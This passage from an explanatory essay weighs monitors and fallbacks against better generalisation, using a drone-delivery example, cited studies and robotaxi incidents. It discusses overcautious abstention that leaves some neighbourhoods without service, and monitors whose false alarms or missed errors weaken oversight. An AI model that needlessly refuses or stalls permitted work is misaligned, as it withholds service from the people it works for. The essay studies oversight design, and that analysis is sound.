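Suppose a single uncaught error in the drone example does irreparable harm. The chance of getting through 1,000 inputs without one is 14% with no measures, 37% with half the error rate, 82% with the monitor and 90% with both. Containment is therefore worth more when errors can't be undone, and so is adding the second measure, even though it changed the average loss very little.

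None of these figures would be acceptable if people's lives were at stake. To reach 99%, the company could do both and also cut the share of unfamiliar inputs from 1% to 0.1%, for instance by flying only on checked routes. Setting a limit on the chance of disaster avoids having to put a price on a death. Treating L as infinite would not work, because no flight would then be worth the risk.

### Which conditions favour each route?

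The table shows the break-even cost in the drone example when one number changes and the others stay the same. Containment is better than halving the error rate if a fallback costs less than the amount in the right-hand column.

| Change to the example | Break-even cost of a fallback |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9 |
| False alarms on familiar inputs fall from 5% to 1% | 57 |
| The monitor catches 60% of errors | 3.8 |
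| The monitor catches 50% or fewer | Containment never wins |
| Unfamiliar inputs are ten times rarer | 1.6 |
| Unfamiliar inputs are ten times more common | 92 |
| An uncaught error is ten times as bad | 149 |

A monitor that catches half of a model's errors or fewer can't do better than an improvement in generalisation that halves them. If it catches more than half, its false-alarm rate on familiar inputs matters most, so a deployer should measure both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate before relying on containment.

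**A safe state within reach.** The loss from a fallback, F, includes any harm the fallback itself may do. If one emergency landing in 50 ends as badly as an uncaught error, F is at least 20, which is enough to make halving the error rate the better choice.

An error counts as caught only if the alarm comes in time to act on it. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) therefore requires a monitor to predict a safety violation early enough for the system or its user to prevent it. If the drone's monitor detects 90% of errors but only 60% of those in time, it catches 54%. Flying more slowly raises this share without any change to the monitor.

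Containment is best when an error would be hard to undo but the fallback is easy to undo. For example, an agent might hold a Bitcoin payment until someone has checked the address. If users can correct a wrong answer in seconds, frequent interruptions may do more harm than the errors, and the effort is better spent on improving the model.

If unfamiliar inputs are very rare, nearly all of the monitor's alarms are false, so containment is worthwhile only if fallbacks do very little harm. Retraining also prevents little harm in this case, and engineers will have few examples to train on. Limits that need no alarm, such as a lower top speed, are often best for rare shifts. Common shifts raise the break-even cost in the table, but they also provide plenty of training data. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar and retraining cuts the error rate on them by 90%, the remaining harm is 2.0 per input. The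 monitor would leave the same harm and also trigger the fallback on 8.7% of inputs. A company should therefore train for shifts that recur and use containment for those it has not met before.

### The debate over priorities

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that developers should treat distribution shift as inevitable and have agents act cautiously when it is detected. More varied training helps, but it can't cover every situation, and the world keeps changing after training ends. Even a perfect learner can't know what to do when the training data don't determine the answer, as with the coffee robot and the vase. People can't supervise every action of a large number of agents, and an AI supervisor may also fail on unfamiliar inputs. An agent that asks for help only when it is unsure takes up much less of people's time. If there are too few supervisors even for that,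 Plaut would not deploy the agent for high-stakes work.

This argument is strongest for shifts that nobody foresaw, but it depends on the agent noticing them. The CoinRun experiments by Plaut's own group showed that detectors can fail badly at this, and Plaut describes such subtle shifts as a major open problem. The approach also needs an agent that reports its uncertainty honestly. Plaut intends it as part of training an agent, not as a way to catch one that hides its intentions.

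The argument for putting generalisation first is that it improves both safety and usefulness, as Plaut acknowledges. Companies also have a commercial reason to pay for better models. Dung and Mai use the term *safety tax* for what developers give up to make a system safe, often some performance, and warn that developers are more likely to skip a safeguard when this tax is high.

The safety tax makes generalisation the more dependable route, because companies will pursue it without being forced to. But for the same reason, a regulator or charity that wants to reduce harm may achieve more by funding containment, which companies are likely to neglect. Companies can also respond to more accurate models by giving them riskier work, which raises L while e falls.

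Critics of containment worry that it gives companies an excuse to deploy weak models. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor that warns on every input makes any neural network safe, but the system performs badly. Some critics think cautious rules can also do harm. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News after the San Francisco blackout that the robotaxis could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that less human involvement would have been safer. He may be right about dark traffic lights, but his claim is much harder to support for closed freeway lanes, where the cars' judgement failed repeatedly.

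Abstention can also deny people a service, and the average loss doesn't show which people are affected. In the drone example, the system falls back on 5% of familiar inputs but on 42% of unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar inputs come mostly from one neighbourhood, its residents will often go without their parcels. Halving the model's error rate lowers the fallback rate on unfamiliar inputs only to 36%, because the monitor still rejects 30% of the right answers. To serve these residents properly, the company has to collect data from their neighbourhood and retrain both the model and the monitor.

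### Turning contained errors into training data

The monitor can help with that, because the inputs it flags are a good source of training examples. In the drone example, it flags 53,700 of a million inputs, including 1,800 of the model's 2,000 errors on unfamiliar inputs. An engineer who labels flagged inputs at random finds one of these errors in every 30, compared with one in every 500 when sampling from all inputs. The drone also avoids the harm these errors would have caused.

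However, flagged inputs don't include the 200 errors that the monitor missed, which are the dangerous ones. If engineers retrain only on flagged inputs, the next monitor may miss the same kinds of error. Random checks of the other inputs would find only one missed error in about 4,700, so checking inputs where a different sensor disagreed with the model is more efficient. Fallbacks also limit what engineers can learn. If a drone lands early, they don't find out whether its planned route was safe, though they can recover part of this information by storing the route and testing it later in simulation.

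Sinha and colleagues warn that a model retrained on the old and new data together can still learn spurious correlations or fail on extremely rare cases. They suggest treating each flight or location as a separate group, which suits training methods such as group DRO.

Experiments by Cao and colleagues show how much improvement can depend on detection. When the researchers called Codex back to programs whose failures had raised no alarm, without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 in the submarine game and all 37 in the simulated online service. They also replayed ten-day runs with either a perfect repairer or a better monitor. The perfect repairer, relying on the program's own checks, raised the value of the completed work by only 1 to 3% of what an undisturbed program would have achieved. The real agent, with a monitor built from records of normal runs, raised it by 35% in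 the game and 28% in the online service.

In the three tasks where the better monitor was useful, it gave false alarms for 52–69% of the programs that still worked after a change. In the online service, it still did better than the programs' own checks unless each call to the agent meant losing more than 3.7 days of work, although above about 3.1 days it was better not to call the agent at all. The monitor's value also depended on the agent's skill. For two weaker models, whose repairs rarely succeeded, the same monitor raised the value of the work only from 38% to 46–47%.
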